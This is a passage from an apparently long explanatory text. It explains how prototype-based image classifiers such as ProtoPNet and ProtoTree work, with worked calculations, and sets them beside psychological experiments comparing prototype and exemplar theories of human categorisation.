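4. For each class k, it multiplies every similarity by a weight wₖⱼ and adds up the results to get the class score.
5. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

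If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The logarithm makes the score very sensitive to small distances. The woodpecker's head, which scores 6.499, would be at a squared distance of about 0.0014 from its prototype, and the wing, which scores 4.392, would be at about 0.012.

A network with two classes and one prototype for each is small enough to work through by hand. One prototype is the head of a red-bellied woodpecker and the other is the head of a hairy woodpecker. In a new photograph, the smallest squared distance is 0.25 for the red-bellied head and 4 for the hairy head. The similarities are

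red-bellied: log(1.25/0.2501) ≈ 1.61,
hairy: log(5/4.0001) ≈ 0.22.

During the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues set the weight to 1 between a class and its own prototypes, and to −0.5 between a class and all the others. The class scores are therefore

red-bellied: 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.22 ≈ 1.50,
hairy: 0.22 − 0.5 × 1.61 ≈ −0.58.

Softmax gives the red-bellied woodpecker a probability of e^1.50/(e^1.50 + e^−0.58), or about 0.89.

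Some of that confidence comes from the bird not resembling a hairy woodpecker. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on this negative reasoning, so the last stage of training pushes the −0.5 weights towards 0. If they reached 0 and the other weights stayed at 1, the scores would be 1.61 and 0.22, and the probability would fall to 0.80. The explanation would then be simpler, because only resemblance to a species would count towards that species.

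The software draws each prototype's box in the display by computing the prototype's similarity to all 49 patches and stretching this map of similarities to the size of the photograph. The box is the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5% of similarity values. If those pixels lie in two separate places, the box also includes the area between them.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

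The distances mean nothing until training has arranged the embeddings sensibly. In the first stage, the network adjusts the embeddings and the prototypes together to make this total as small as possible:

CrsEnt + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the cluster and separation losses count, and have nothing to do with the λ in the Bayesian Case Model. Each loss is an average over the training photographs:

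- CrsEnt, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class.
- Clst, the cluster loss, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of the photograph and any prototype of its own class.
- Sep, the separation loss, is minus the smallest squared distance between any patch and any prototype of another class.

If the bird in the worked example were a training photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it would contribute 0.12 to CrsEnt, 0.25 to Clst and −4 to Sep. Training would push the 0.25 towards 0 and make the −4 more negative, moving the photograph closer to the red-bellied woodpecker's head and further from the hairy woodpecker's.

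The cluster loss requires only one of the class's ten prototypes to be close. It doesn't make the ten differ from each other, so several may end up as near-copies of the same head. The separation loss would penalise a feature that is very common among red-bellied woodpeckers but also appears in other species, so training favours features that distinguish the species over those that are only typical of it.

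The next stage, projection, replaces each learned prototype pⱼ with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same class, which is the patch z that minimises ‖z − pⱼ‖. This changes the numbers that the classifier uses and could therefore change its answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct answer unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The required lead is 2m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, depends on how far they may move. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always more than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead must exceed 20 log 2, or about 13.9 points. The proof therefore covers only photographs classified by a wide margin. For other photographs, the researchers have to check the accuracy after projection, when they retrain the weights wₖⱼ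 anyway.

The finished ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same convolutional network without prototypes, depending on which network it was built on. Adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8%, but made the list of prototypes behind each answer much longer.

### What later versions change

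Even one ProtoPNet makes 2,000 comparisons for every photograph, too many for a person to read. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged part-prototypes in a decision tree, with one prototype at each branching point. In this model, ProtoTree, if d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch, the photograph goes right with weight exp(−d) and left with weight 1 − exp(−d), so a closer match sends more weight right. At a distance of 0.5, 61% of the weight goes right, and at a distance of 2, only 14% does. The weights along a path are multiplied, so a path that goes right at the first of these prototypes and left at the second gets a weight of 0.61 × 0.86, or about 0.52.

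Each path ends in a list of class probabilities, and the tree averages these lists using the path weights. Nauta and colleagues found that they could replace the trained tree with one that follows a single path without losing accuracy. For 200 bird species, they needed roughly 200 prototypes and about eight decisions per photograph. In their example, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager. The missing stripe is part of the explanation, so the reader sees a picture of a feature the bird does not have.

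To avoid near-identical prototypes, TesNet replaces each class's prototypes with "basis concepts" and trains them to be at right angles to each other (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*). Two concepts at right angles have no direction in common, so they can't both represent the same head.

ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, which makes sense for features such as a white wing bar. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes how each class has a fixed number of slots, each of which starts as a mixture of all the prototypes in a common pool. Training gradually narrows the mixture until the slot holds a single prototype. To discourage prototypes that match the background, ProtoPool also scores a prototype by its highest similarity to any patch minus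 its average similarity to all of them. A prototype of plain sky with a similarity of 2.0 everywhere scores 0, whereas a prototype of a head with a similarity of 2.0 in one place and an average of 0.2 scores 1.8.

*Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues, 2026) replaces distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings, not their lengths. Suppose a prototype is (1, 2) and two patches are (3, 6) and (2, 1). The patch (2, 1) is closer by distance, at 1.4 compared with 4.5. But (3, 6) has the higher cosine similarity, a perfect 1 compared with 0.8, because it points in the same direction as the prototype. The best-matching patch, and therefore the position of the box, depends on which measure the model uses.

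With one underlying network, the change raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 69.2% to 78.6% and cut the number of prototypes from 1,983 to 1,062. The *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) reports that most of the improvement comes from ignoring the embeddings' length. When the researchers scaled all embeddings to the same length and went back to using distance, accuracy was within a percentage point of the cosine version in all but one case. This is unsurprising, because the squared distance between embeddings of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. The gain may be smaller with more training, since the researchers used a shorter schedule than the original ProtoPNet and think the longer one had probably helped the distance version.

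*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the original. Its system learns 1,024 prototypes without class labels, on top of a large, unchanged vision network, and assigns each image patch to exactly one prototype. Each photograph can use at most 16 prototypes. They represent parts such as a wheel or a dog's nose, rather than what is typical of a class. A second network combines the prototypes before a classifier gives the label, so the score is no longer a simple sum of resemblances.

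### Between one summary and every remembered case

The Bayesian Case Model is closer to psychologists' prototype models than to their exemplar models because it keeps one representative per cluster, although that representative is a real case rather than an average. The model also labels each feature 0 or 1 to specify which features to compare, information that an average alone does not provide.

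MMD-critic can fall almost anywhere between a prototype model and an exemplar model, depending on how many prototypes the researcher asks for. With one prototype per class, its classifier compares each new case with a single representative of each class. If every training case is a prototype, the MMD is 0 and the method becomes nearest-neighbour classification. This is close to an exemplar model, except that only the most similar training case affects the decision.

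ProtoPNet also falls between exemplar and prototype models. It adds up similarities to several stored items, as an exemplar model does, but keeps only a small part of its training data, like a prototype model. The bird dataset has about 30 training photographs of each species, which makes roughly 1,500 patches, and the network keeps ten of them. However, both psychological accounts usually concern whole things, while ProtoPNet compares parts. ProtoTree fits neither account well, because a series of yes-or-no decisions about parts works more like a rule.

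Chen and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's reasoning as qualitatively similar to the way ornithologists and doctors explain difficult classifications. But researchers can adjust the number of prototypes, which determines whether the network is closer to one psychological model or the other. Moffett and colleagues used an automatic search to choose a number from 1 to 16 per class, judging the results by accuracy and by technical measures of the prototypes. The search did not depend on how many examples people use when they learn to recognise a bird.

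## Laboratory experiments on how people learn categories

Psychologists who study how people learn categories usually invent the categories, because adults already know a lot about birds and furniture and nobody can reconstruct which examples they learned from. With dot patterns, coloured shapes or nonsense words, the experimenter decides which examples each participant sees. Participants typically guess the category of each example, learn whether they were right, and later classify some new examples.

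Researchers mainly disagree about whether people retain one summary of each category from this training, as in a prototype model, or many individual members, as in an exemplar model. The first findings seemed to favour prototypes strongly, but exemplar theorists then showed that their own models predicted most of the same results.

### The pattern nobody had seen

To make a category of dot patterns, an experimenter scatters nine dots over a 30-by-30 grid. This pattern is the prototype. During training, participants see only distortions of it, in which each dot has moved a little. Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the genesis of abstract ideas*, found that people who had learned a set of distortions could classify the unseen prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category.

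Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, review later studies in which people classified the unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised on. When the test came several days after practice, people had forgotten the practised patterns more than the prototype. The natural explanation is that people average the patterns as they learn and remember the average for longer than the individual patterns.

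### Typicality and shared features

Experimenters built the dot patterns around a prototype, but nobody designed everyday categories that way, so Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for what makes some members of everyday categories more typical than others. They chose 20 members of each of six categories, ranging from very typical to doubtful. For furniture, a chair was very typical and a telephone was doubtful. They gave each of 400 students six of these words and 90 seconds per word to list the attributes of what it named.

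Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by how many of the category's 20 members had it. For example, if nine pieces of furniture had legs, each of the nine got nine points for "has legs". A member's total measured how much it had in common with the rest of the category. Rosch and Mervis compared these totals with typicality ratings from other people. They also counted the attributes shared by all five of the most typical members, and those shared by all five of the least typical.

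| Category | Rank correlation of shared attributes with typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical members | Attributes common to the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Yet Rosch and Mervis found that participants and audiences kept insisting that the members must have many things in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. The last two columns suggest why. People who hear "vehicle" probably think of cars, trucks and buses, which do have a lot in common. A display that shows only typical members could encourage the same mistake.

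Rosch and Mervis also asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item, and the typical items belonged more clearly to a single category. But these are correlations in categories that people had known since childhood. To control what people learned, they made up categories of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with their own category and fewer with the other one were easier to learn and quicker to identify, and people rated them as more typical.

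People are inconsistent about whether borderline items belong to everyday categories. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They consistently counted chairs as furniture and excluded cucumbers, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their minds between sessions. Hampton later found that, for most borderline items, people's typicality ratings predicted how often they would put the item in the category.

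These results fit a prototype model, in which an item belongs to a category if it is close enough to the centre, and fit equally well an exemplar model, in which the item is compared with remembered members. A chair shares attributes with many other pieces of furniture, so it is close both to the average piece and to many remembered ones. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the exemplar model, treating typicality as the sum of an item's similarities to the stored members. As Rosch warned, typicality ratings therefore can't show which model is right.

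### Medin and Schaffer's nine cards

To distinguish between the two accounts, Medin and Schaffer needed an item that was close to the average of its category but similar to few of its members. They used cards showing geometric shapes that differed in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two values, coded here as 1 and 0, so a card coded 1110 might show one small red triangle. Participants trained on five cards from category A and four from category B. Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure, and at least 30 studies had used it by 2000.

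| Category A card | Mean errors in learning | Category B card | Mean errors in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 4.9 | 1100 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | 3.3 | 0110 | 5.2 |
| 1011 | 3.2 | 0001 | 3.9 |
| 1101 | 4.8 | 0000 | 3.1 |
| 0111 | 4.5 | | |

In category A, 1 is the more common value in every position, so the prototype is 1111, a card that nobody saw in training. Cards 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second position, where only 1110 matches the prototype. A prototype model therefore predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn as 1010, whatever importance people attach to each feature.

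An exemplar model usually predicts more errors on card 1110 than on card 1010. Card 1010 differs by one feature from two other A cards and from no B card. Card 1110 differs by one feature from one other A card and from two B cards, so people should often put it in category B. The 32 participants averaged 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010.

Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, the context model, multiplies the similarities of individual features instead of adding them. Each feature on which two cards differ multiplies the cards' similarity by a number between 0 and 1, so a single important difference can outweigh many resemblances. Their example is a mannequin, which looks like a person in many respects, though people don't count it as one. In the model, the probability that a person answers A is the card's total similarity to the stored A cards, divided by its total similarity to all the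 stored cards.

If every difference multiplies the similarity by 0.2, the card 1010 has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to each of two other A cards and 0.008 to each of the remaining two, for a total of 1.416. Its similarities to the B cards add up to 0.128, so the predicted probability of A is 1.416/1.544, or 92%. The same calculation for 1110 gives 76%. In the test after training, people put 1010 in category A 88% of the time and 1110 78% of the time, but that difference was not statistically significant.

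The model also accurately predicts how people classify the unseen prototype, 1111. This card differs by one feature from four of the five A cards and by at least two from every B card. Its similarity is 0.84 to category A and 0.09 to category B, so the model predicts that people will put it in A with a probability of 90%, higher than for 1110, a card they had practised on. In the test, participants put 1111 in category A 94% of the time, and none of the 32 recognised it as a new card.

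Medin and Schaffer's evidence has limits. Thirteen of the 32 people never got through the nine cards without an error in 16 attempts. When Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces, 18 of another 32 people never managed an error-free run in 32 attempts, and the difference between the two critical items was reliable only among those who did. The exemplar and prototype models also fitted the final tests about equally well. For the cards, the rank correlation between predictions and answers was 0.81 for the context model and 0.79 for a general model that covers prototype theories, though the general model had an extra term for memory of individual cards. The context model was clearly better at predicting which items people would find hard to learn.

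### The generalised context model

In 1986, the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to things that vary continuously, such as the size of a circle. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, set out a standard version of this generalised context model. For a new item i and a remembered member j,

dᵢⱼ = c Σₖ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|,
sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ),
P(A | i) = (sum of sᵢⱼ over A) / (sum of sᵢⱼ over A + sum of sᵢⱼ over B).

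Here xᵢₖ is the value of item i on dimension k, such as its size. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and represent how much attention the person pays to each dimension. The higher the person's sensitivity, c, the faster similarity falls with distance. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the model multiplies similarities as Medin and Schaffer's does. With four two-valued features, equal weights and c = 6.44, each differing feature multiplies the similarity by 0.2, as in the example with the cards.

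The attention weights give the model much of its power. If only colour separates two categories, a learner can put nearly all the weight on colour, so that two red cards of different sizes count as almost identical. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky recorded how often people mistook each of 16 stimuli for another, then used these mistakes to work out the distances between the stimuli. With those distances and shifts in attention, the exemplar model accurately predicted how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorisation tasks.

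An example with two invented insect species shows how far the accounts can differ. The insects vary only in darkness, on a scale from 0 to 10. The known members of species A have values of 0, 1 and 8, and those of species B have 5, 6 and 7. A new insect has a darkness of 7.8. With c set to 2, similarity is exp(−2 × distance).

In the exemplar model, the new insect's similarity to the A member at 8 is e^−0.4, or 0.670, and the other two A members add almost nothing. For species B, the similarities are 0.004, 0.027 and 0.202, or 0.233 in all. The probability of A is therefore

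0.670/(0.670 + 0.233) ≈ 0.74.

The prototype model replaces each species with its average, which is 3 for A and 6 for B. The new insect is 4.8 from one and 1.8 from the other, so the probability of A is

e^−9.6/(e^−9.6 + e^−3.6) ≈ 0.002.

One model makes A the likely answer, while the other makes it very unlikely. They also disagree about an insect with a darkness of exactly 3. The prototype model gives A a probability above 0.99 because the insect matches the average of A. The exemplar model gives A a probability of about 0.50 because no known insect looks like that and the nearest members of the two species are equally far away.

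Species A has an outlier on the far side of species B. If that third member had a darkness of 2 instead of 8, both models would put the insect at 7.8 in species B with near certainty. Medin and Schaffer point out that nearly every model predicts that people will classify prototypes well, so an experimenter has to take special care in designing the categories to tell the models apart.

### How stored examples produce a prototype

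People forget individual examples faster than a prototype they never saw. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, used a computer simulation to show how this could happen even if people store only individual examples. The program, MINERVA 2, stores every experience separately and never computes an average during learning.

Each experience in the simulation is a list of 23 numbers, all either 1 or −1. Ten stand for the category's name and 13 for the pattern. Hintzman made up three prototypes and produced examples of each by reversing the sign of four of the 13 pattern numbers at random. The program stored three examples of one category, six of another and nine of the third, but none of the prototypes.

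To classify a pattern, the program compares it with every stored example at once. Similarity is the share of numbers that match minus the share that don't, and the program cubes it to get each example's weight. A similarity of 0.8 becomes a weight of 0.512, while 0.2 becomes 0.008, so close matches dominate. The program then multiplies the numbers in each example by that example's weight and adds up the results.

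When Hintzman gave the program only a category's name, the combined response resembled the prototype. In one run with the nine-example category, the response had the wrong sign on one of the 13 numbers, whereas every stored example differed from the prototype on four. The examples had been distorted in different places, so their distortions largely cancelled out when the program averaged them, which it did only when it searched its memory.

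The same process explains the forgetting. Each stored example matches the prototype on nine numbers and differs on four, which gives a similarity of 5/13. Cubed, that is about 0.057, so nine such examples together give a response of 0.51. A stored example matches its own record perfectly and gets a response of 1 from that record alone, so at first the program classifies old examples best. Hintzman then erased stored numbers at random, each with a probability of 75%. The response to an old example depended heavily on one record, which was now badly damaged, while the response to the prototype depended on what remained of nine. Across 300 simulated participants, accuracy fell less for prototypes than for old examples, as it does with people.

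MINERVA 2 also reproduced people's tendency to put a random pattern in whichever category had the most training examples, which is hard to explain with prototypes. If people averaged the examples, the largest category should have the most accurate prototype, and they should be better at recognising that a random pattern doesn't belong to it. The simulation put 22% of random patterns in the category with three examples, 31% in the one with six and 34% in the one with nine. The more examples of a category there are in memory, the more likely one is to resemble the pattern by chance.

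Forgetting was faster in the simulation than in people until Hintzman stored six copies of each example. The simulation doesn't prove that people never form averages, but it removes the main reason for thinking they must, because both accounts predict good memory for an unseen prototype.

Posner and Keele's results had suggested that varied examples teach a category better than typical ones, but Hintzman questioned this too. People trained on more distorted patterns had later done better with new patterns than people trained on mildly distorted ones. But both groups had practised until they reached a set standard, and the group with the more distorted patterns had needed more practice to reach it. In a later experiment by Donald Homa and a colleague, both groups had the same number of practice trials, and the group trained on mildly distorted patterns did better.

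### The case for prototypes early in learning

By the 1990s, exemplar models had become the standard account. Smith and Minda objected that the evidence came from a narrow set of experiments. Most used about four items per category, repeated many times, and the categories overlapped so much that members of the same category had little in common. In those conditions, people may memorise which item goes with which label. Researchers also tended to analyse only answers given after training, when participants already knew the items well.

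Smith and Minda used larger and more coherent categories, and followed each participant from the start. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted 14 nonsense words into two groups of seven over 392 trials. The words in each group were variations on a prototype, such as *banuly* for one group and *kepiro* for the other. In half of the design, every word shared at least four of its six letters with its group's prototype. In the other half, each group had one exception that shared five letters with the opposite prototype, so a word such as *kepilo* might belong with *banuly*.

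Smith and Minda fitted prototype and exemplar models to each person's answers at successive stages of training. In an earlier study with a colleague, they had found that averaging over participants put the prototype model at a disadvantage and hid how well it described many individuals. Across four experiments, the exemplar model fitted better from the start when categories were small and poorly separated. When categories were larger and better separated, the prototype model fitted much better at first but gradually lost its advantage as training went on.

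Smith and Minda suggest that people begin with a rough summary and later memorise individual items. In 2000, they reanalysed 30 sets of results from the 5-4 structure and argued that the exemplar model's advantage there came mostly from the items people had practised on. People classify those items especially well, and a prototype model can match this if it also includes memory for particular items. On this view, the classic evidence for exemplar models shows that people remember what they have practised, but not that they use those memories to classify new items.

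### The exemplar theorists' reply

Exemplar theorists answer that a change in how people use their memories can look like a change in what they store. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity depends on context, because people shift their attention between dimensions and become more or less sensitive to differences. Early in training, a learner may remember the individual items but barely be able to tell them apart.

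In the insect example, if c falls from 2 to 0.2, every known insect counts as fairly similar to the new one, and the outlier at 8 no longer dominates. The exemplar model's probability for A then drops from 0.74 to 0.40, close to the 0.35 that the prototype model gives with the same c. The learner still stores six separate insects, but an experimenter would find it hard to distinguish this learner from one who had stored two averages.

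Low sensitivity alone does not make the exemplar model fit the early stages, because it also pushes every probability towards 50%. Smith and Minda had already let the sensitivity parameter, c, take any value from 0 to 20, and the model still fitted those stages badly. In 2002, Nosofsky and Safa Zaki identified a further assumption in the standard formula, that people choose each category in proportion to the evidence for it. Under this assumption, someone with evidence of 60 to 40 in favour of B would answer B only 60% of the time, whereas a real participant might answer B nearly every time.

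Nosofsky and Zaki therefore raised each category's total similarity to a power before comparing them. With a power of 10, the insensitive exemplar model gives A a probability of about 0.02, and its predictions resemble the answers of someone who uses prototypes confidently. They reported that this version accounted for all of Smith and Minda's results and predicted people's answers to new items better than prototype models did.

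This is a strong reply to the claim that only prototypes can explain early learning. It also makes the dispute harder to settle, since an exemplar model with enough adjustable parameters can match a prototype model's predictions on many tasks. Predictions for new items are therefore better evidence than the fit to practised ones, because a model can't rely on stored answers for items it hasn't encountered.

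A second reply is that the test itself may produce some of the prototype advantage that earlier researchers credited to training. In many dot-pattern studies, people accept the prototype as a member more often than exemplar models predict. *False Prototype Enhancement Effects* reports two experiments in which participants saw no patterns in training, although the experimenters led them to believe that patterns had flashed by too quickly to notice. Participants still rated prototypes as more likely to be members of a category, so they must have worked out during the test which patterns belonged together. In two further experiments, the preference for prototypes grew when prototypes and mild distortions appeared more often in the test.

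### Evidence for both kinds of memory

Brain imaging adds evidence beyond participants' answers. Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova (2018) fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each person's classifications, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with the quantities in each model. The prototype model was the better fit for almost three-quarters of the participants. Its quantities matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the front part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They found no significant match for the exemplar model.

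Other imaging studies had found the reverse, so in 2020 Bowman, Takako Iwashita and Zeithamova designed a task to encourage both kinds of memory. In tests during training, activity in the same two regions followed the prototype model, while activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes followed the exemplar model. In the final test, brain activity followed only the prototype model. People may therefore store a category both as a prototype and as individual examples, and draw on either.

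These results suggest that the question "prototypes or exemplars?" may be too simple, but they don't confirm the sequence Smith and Minda found, in which exemplar models did better late in training. Here the evidence for exemplars was present during training and absent at the end. The method also shares a weakness with the behavioural studies. An item close to the average is usually close to many members too, so the two models often predict similar patterns of activity, and a region whose activity fits the prototype model may not be computing an average.

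### When similarity is not enough

Both sides of this dispute assume that people classify by similarity. Some categories have strict definitions, and people can apply those instead. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate odd numbers by how good an example each was. People rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, and they were quicker to confirm that good examples belonged to the category. People gave graded ratings even when they had just agreed that a number is either odd or not.

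People decide whether 447 is odd by looking at its last digit, not by comparing it with 3. Yet Armstrong and colleagues found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others and respond to them faster. Graded ratings and faster responses therefore don't prove that people use resemblance to decide what belongs in a category, even for furniture or fruit. The result doesn't show that furniture has a hidden definition either.

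Lance Rips (1989) found that people could judge an object more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. He asked them about a round object with a diameter between those of a US quarter and a pizza. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The law fixes the size of a quarter, while pizzas vary in size. Hampton's example of the watermelon and the basketball also illustrates the role of variation, but Rips's participants judged similarity separately from category membership.

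Rips's result may depend on how hard people think. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman (1994) reproduced it only when participants had to talk through their decisions. When people answered without explaining themselves, their category judgements followed similarity. This gives some support to prototype explanations, since many everyday judgements are quick. But someone studying an explanation to decide whether a classifier is right is more like the participants who had to explain their decisions.

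Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) argued that similarity can't hold a concept together without background theories about how the world works. In their best-known example, a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and we conclude that the guest is drunk. Jumping into pools is not a typical feature of drunk people, and the guest need not resemble any drunk person we remember. We put the guest in that category because being drunk would explain the behaviour. Medin did think similarity was important, and had proposed the context model seven years earlier.

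Theories also link features. A list of a bird's attributes might include wings, a light body and the ability to fly, but people also know that the first two make the third possible. Hampton replies that a concept with such links still closely resembles a prototype, because it has features, its members vary in how typical they are, and an object with the right features in the wrong relations is a poor match. He argues that theory-based accounts need something like a prototype anyway to explain typicality and borderline cases.

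If Hampton is right, prototype theory still holds, but a picture cannot fully show a prototype. A photograph of a typical bird shows the wings but not why they matter, and only a viewer who already knows about flight will supply the reason.

We learn little about prior knowledge from the laboratory dispute, because the experimenters designed their tasks to exclude it. Wills notes in *Models of Categorization* that the formal models mostly concern adults classifying abstract shapes in tasks where prior knowledge is unlikely to help. A model's good fit to results with nonsense words is therefore weak evidence about how a doctor recognises a disease.

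### What is left of the premise

The experiments support a looser version of the premise that people categorise by similarity to typical cases. People often categorise by similarity to what they have seen, and typical cases are usually the easiest to classify. Evidence that people also store a summary of the category seems to depend on the category's size and coherence, how long they have practised, and how the experimenter analyses their answers. Hampton considers it established that people form prototypes under some conditions, but thinks it is still an open question whether their everyday concepts work that way.

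People who see a prototype explanation are also in a very different position from the participants in these studies. Smith and Minda's students had 392 trials, with feedback, to learn 14 words, whereas a user of a classifier may see only one or two pictures. With one picture per class, the prototype and exemplar models become identical, because the average of one example is that example.

The dispute matters when a designer chooses which further examples to show. Suppose a classifier compares each invented insect with all six known members, as the exemplar model does, and labels the insect at 7.8 as species A. If a display shows one typical member of each species, A at 1 and B at 6, a viewer who compares the new insect with those two will expect the classifier to answer B, however people store categories. If the display also shows the unusual member of A at 8, a viewer who compares the new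 insect with each picture in turn will correctly expect A, but one who averages the two A pictures will get 4.5 and still expect B.

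## Natural categories and teaching by typical examples

Prototype and exemplar models need numerical values for the features of each object. Psychologists can supply these for coloured shapes they invent themselves, but for a long time they had none for photographs, because nobody knows which features people compare when they look at a photograph of, say, a bird. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, used neural networks to convert each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and then fitted both models to people's judgements of real images.

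A model that fits people's answers may describe how they categorise birds without showing which birds to use to teach a beginner. Teaching experiments investigate this by varying the examples that learners see.

### Fitting the two models to photographs

Battleday and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. It has ten categories, including birds, cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Each of 2,570 people sorted 200 photographs into these categories, which produced 511,400 usable judgements, or about 50 per photograph. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so they look blurred when enlarged, and people sometimes disagreed. People chose the correct category 95% of the time on average, and most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks.

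The best embeddings came from two networks that other researchers designed to classify images. AlexNet, the older one, represents each photograph with 1,024 numbers and classified 82% of these photographs correctly. DenseNet uses 456 numbers and classified 93% correctly. The prototype model compares a photograph with the average embedding of each category, and the exemplar model compares it with all 1,000 photographs in each category.

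The more flexible versions of both models also give each number in the embedding a weight. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. A photograph differs from the average cat by 1 on the first number and 3 on the second, and from the average dog by 2 and 1. The squared distances are 10 for the cat and 5 for the dog, so a simple prototype model gives "dog" a probability of about 99%. If people mostly ignore whatever the second number measures, we can reduce its weight to 0.1. The squared distances become 1.9 and 4.1, and the model now gives "cat" a probability of about 90%.

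The researchers chose the weights that best predicted people's answers. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, point out that in machine learning, "fitting a model" usually means learning to give the true labels, whereas in psychology it means reproducing people's answers, including their mistakes.

The choice of embedding mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both models predicted people's answers well with embeddings from AlexNet or DenseNet, but badly with raw pixels, hand-designed descriptions of edges, or embeddings from a network that had learned without labels. With each kind of embedding, the weighted prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, although they made one comparison per category instead of 1,000.

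In an earlier version of the work, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) concluded that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. In the published article they claim only that the two are comparable, which is the safer conclusion. One prototype model had a separate set of weights for each category, giving it 4,561 adjustable parameters with DenseNet, compared with 458 for the most flexible exemplar model. The researchers did not try an equally flexible exemplar model because it would have needed too much computation. But a prototype model with a single set of weights also performed about as well as the exemplar model, and using a score that penalises extra parameters changed the results little.

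### Why prototypes do well with photographs

Part of the answer is that a simple prototype model separates two categories with a straight boundary halfway between their averages, whereas an exemplar model can draw a boundary of almost any shape. In the earlier example with invented insects, the prototype model put an insect with a darkness of 7.8 in species B, but the exemplar model put it in species A because one member of A was darker than all of B.

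Suppose we also measure wing length, which is 10 mm in every A and 2 mm in every B. The average darkness and wing length are (3, 10) for A and (6, 2) for B. An insect with a darkness of 7.8 and 10 mm wings is 4.8 from the average A and 8.2 from the average B, so both models put it in species A, and the odd dark member of A no longer causes a problem.

Battleday and colleagues tested how general this is by simulating artificial categories of increasing complexity. They varied the number of dimensions and training examples, and averaged the results over 300 sets of categories for each setting. For complex categories with few dimensions, the exemplar model's advantage grew with the number of training examples. With many dimensions and many examples, the two models did equally well. Most laboratory experiments had used few dimensions, so their support for exemplar models may not apply to photographs.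 However, every dimension in these simulations could help to tell the categories apart, and adding measurements unrelated to the species would not help a prototype model catch up.

The other part of the answer is that AlexNet and DenseNet make their final decision by drawing straight boundaries through their embeddings, so training arranges the photographs to suit such boundaries. A prototype model applied to those embeddings benefits from that arrangement, whether or not people's minds contain anything like it. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that prototype models also did as well as exemplar models on raw pixels and edge descriptions, which nobody designed for straight boundaries. However, both models predicted people's judgements poorly from those inputs, so their similar performance tells us little about how people categorise.

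### A good fit to people is not a match with the network

The argument for prototype explanations needs people and networks to categorise photographs in the same way. The successful models do not establish this, because they combined embeddings from a network with weights from human data. The simplest prototype model, which could not reweight the embedding, predicted people's categorisations less well than the network's own output probabilities did.

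Those output probabilities are the better guide to how the network decides. On photographs that people agreed about, they predicted people's answers about as well as the weighted models did, as expected, since people and the network were both usually right. If a person labels 95% of the photographs correctly and a network labels 93% correctly, they must agree on at least 88%, even if they never make a mistake on the same one.

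Ambiguous photographs are a more informative test, and the weighted models predicted people's answers to them better than the network did. Battleday and colleagues also compared each model's second most likely label with people's second most common answer. The best prototype model's label matched 3 percentage points more often than the network's and 2 points more often than the exemplar model's. The network's embedding therefore contains some of the information people use to classify a blurred animal, but the network does not use it as people do.

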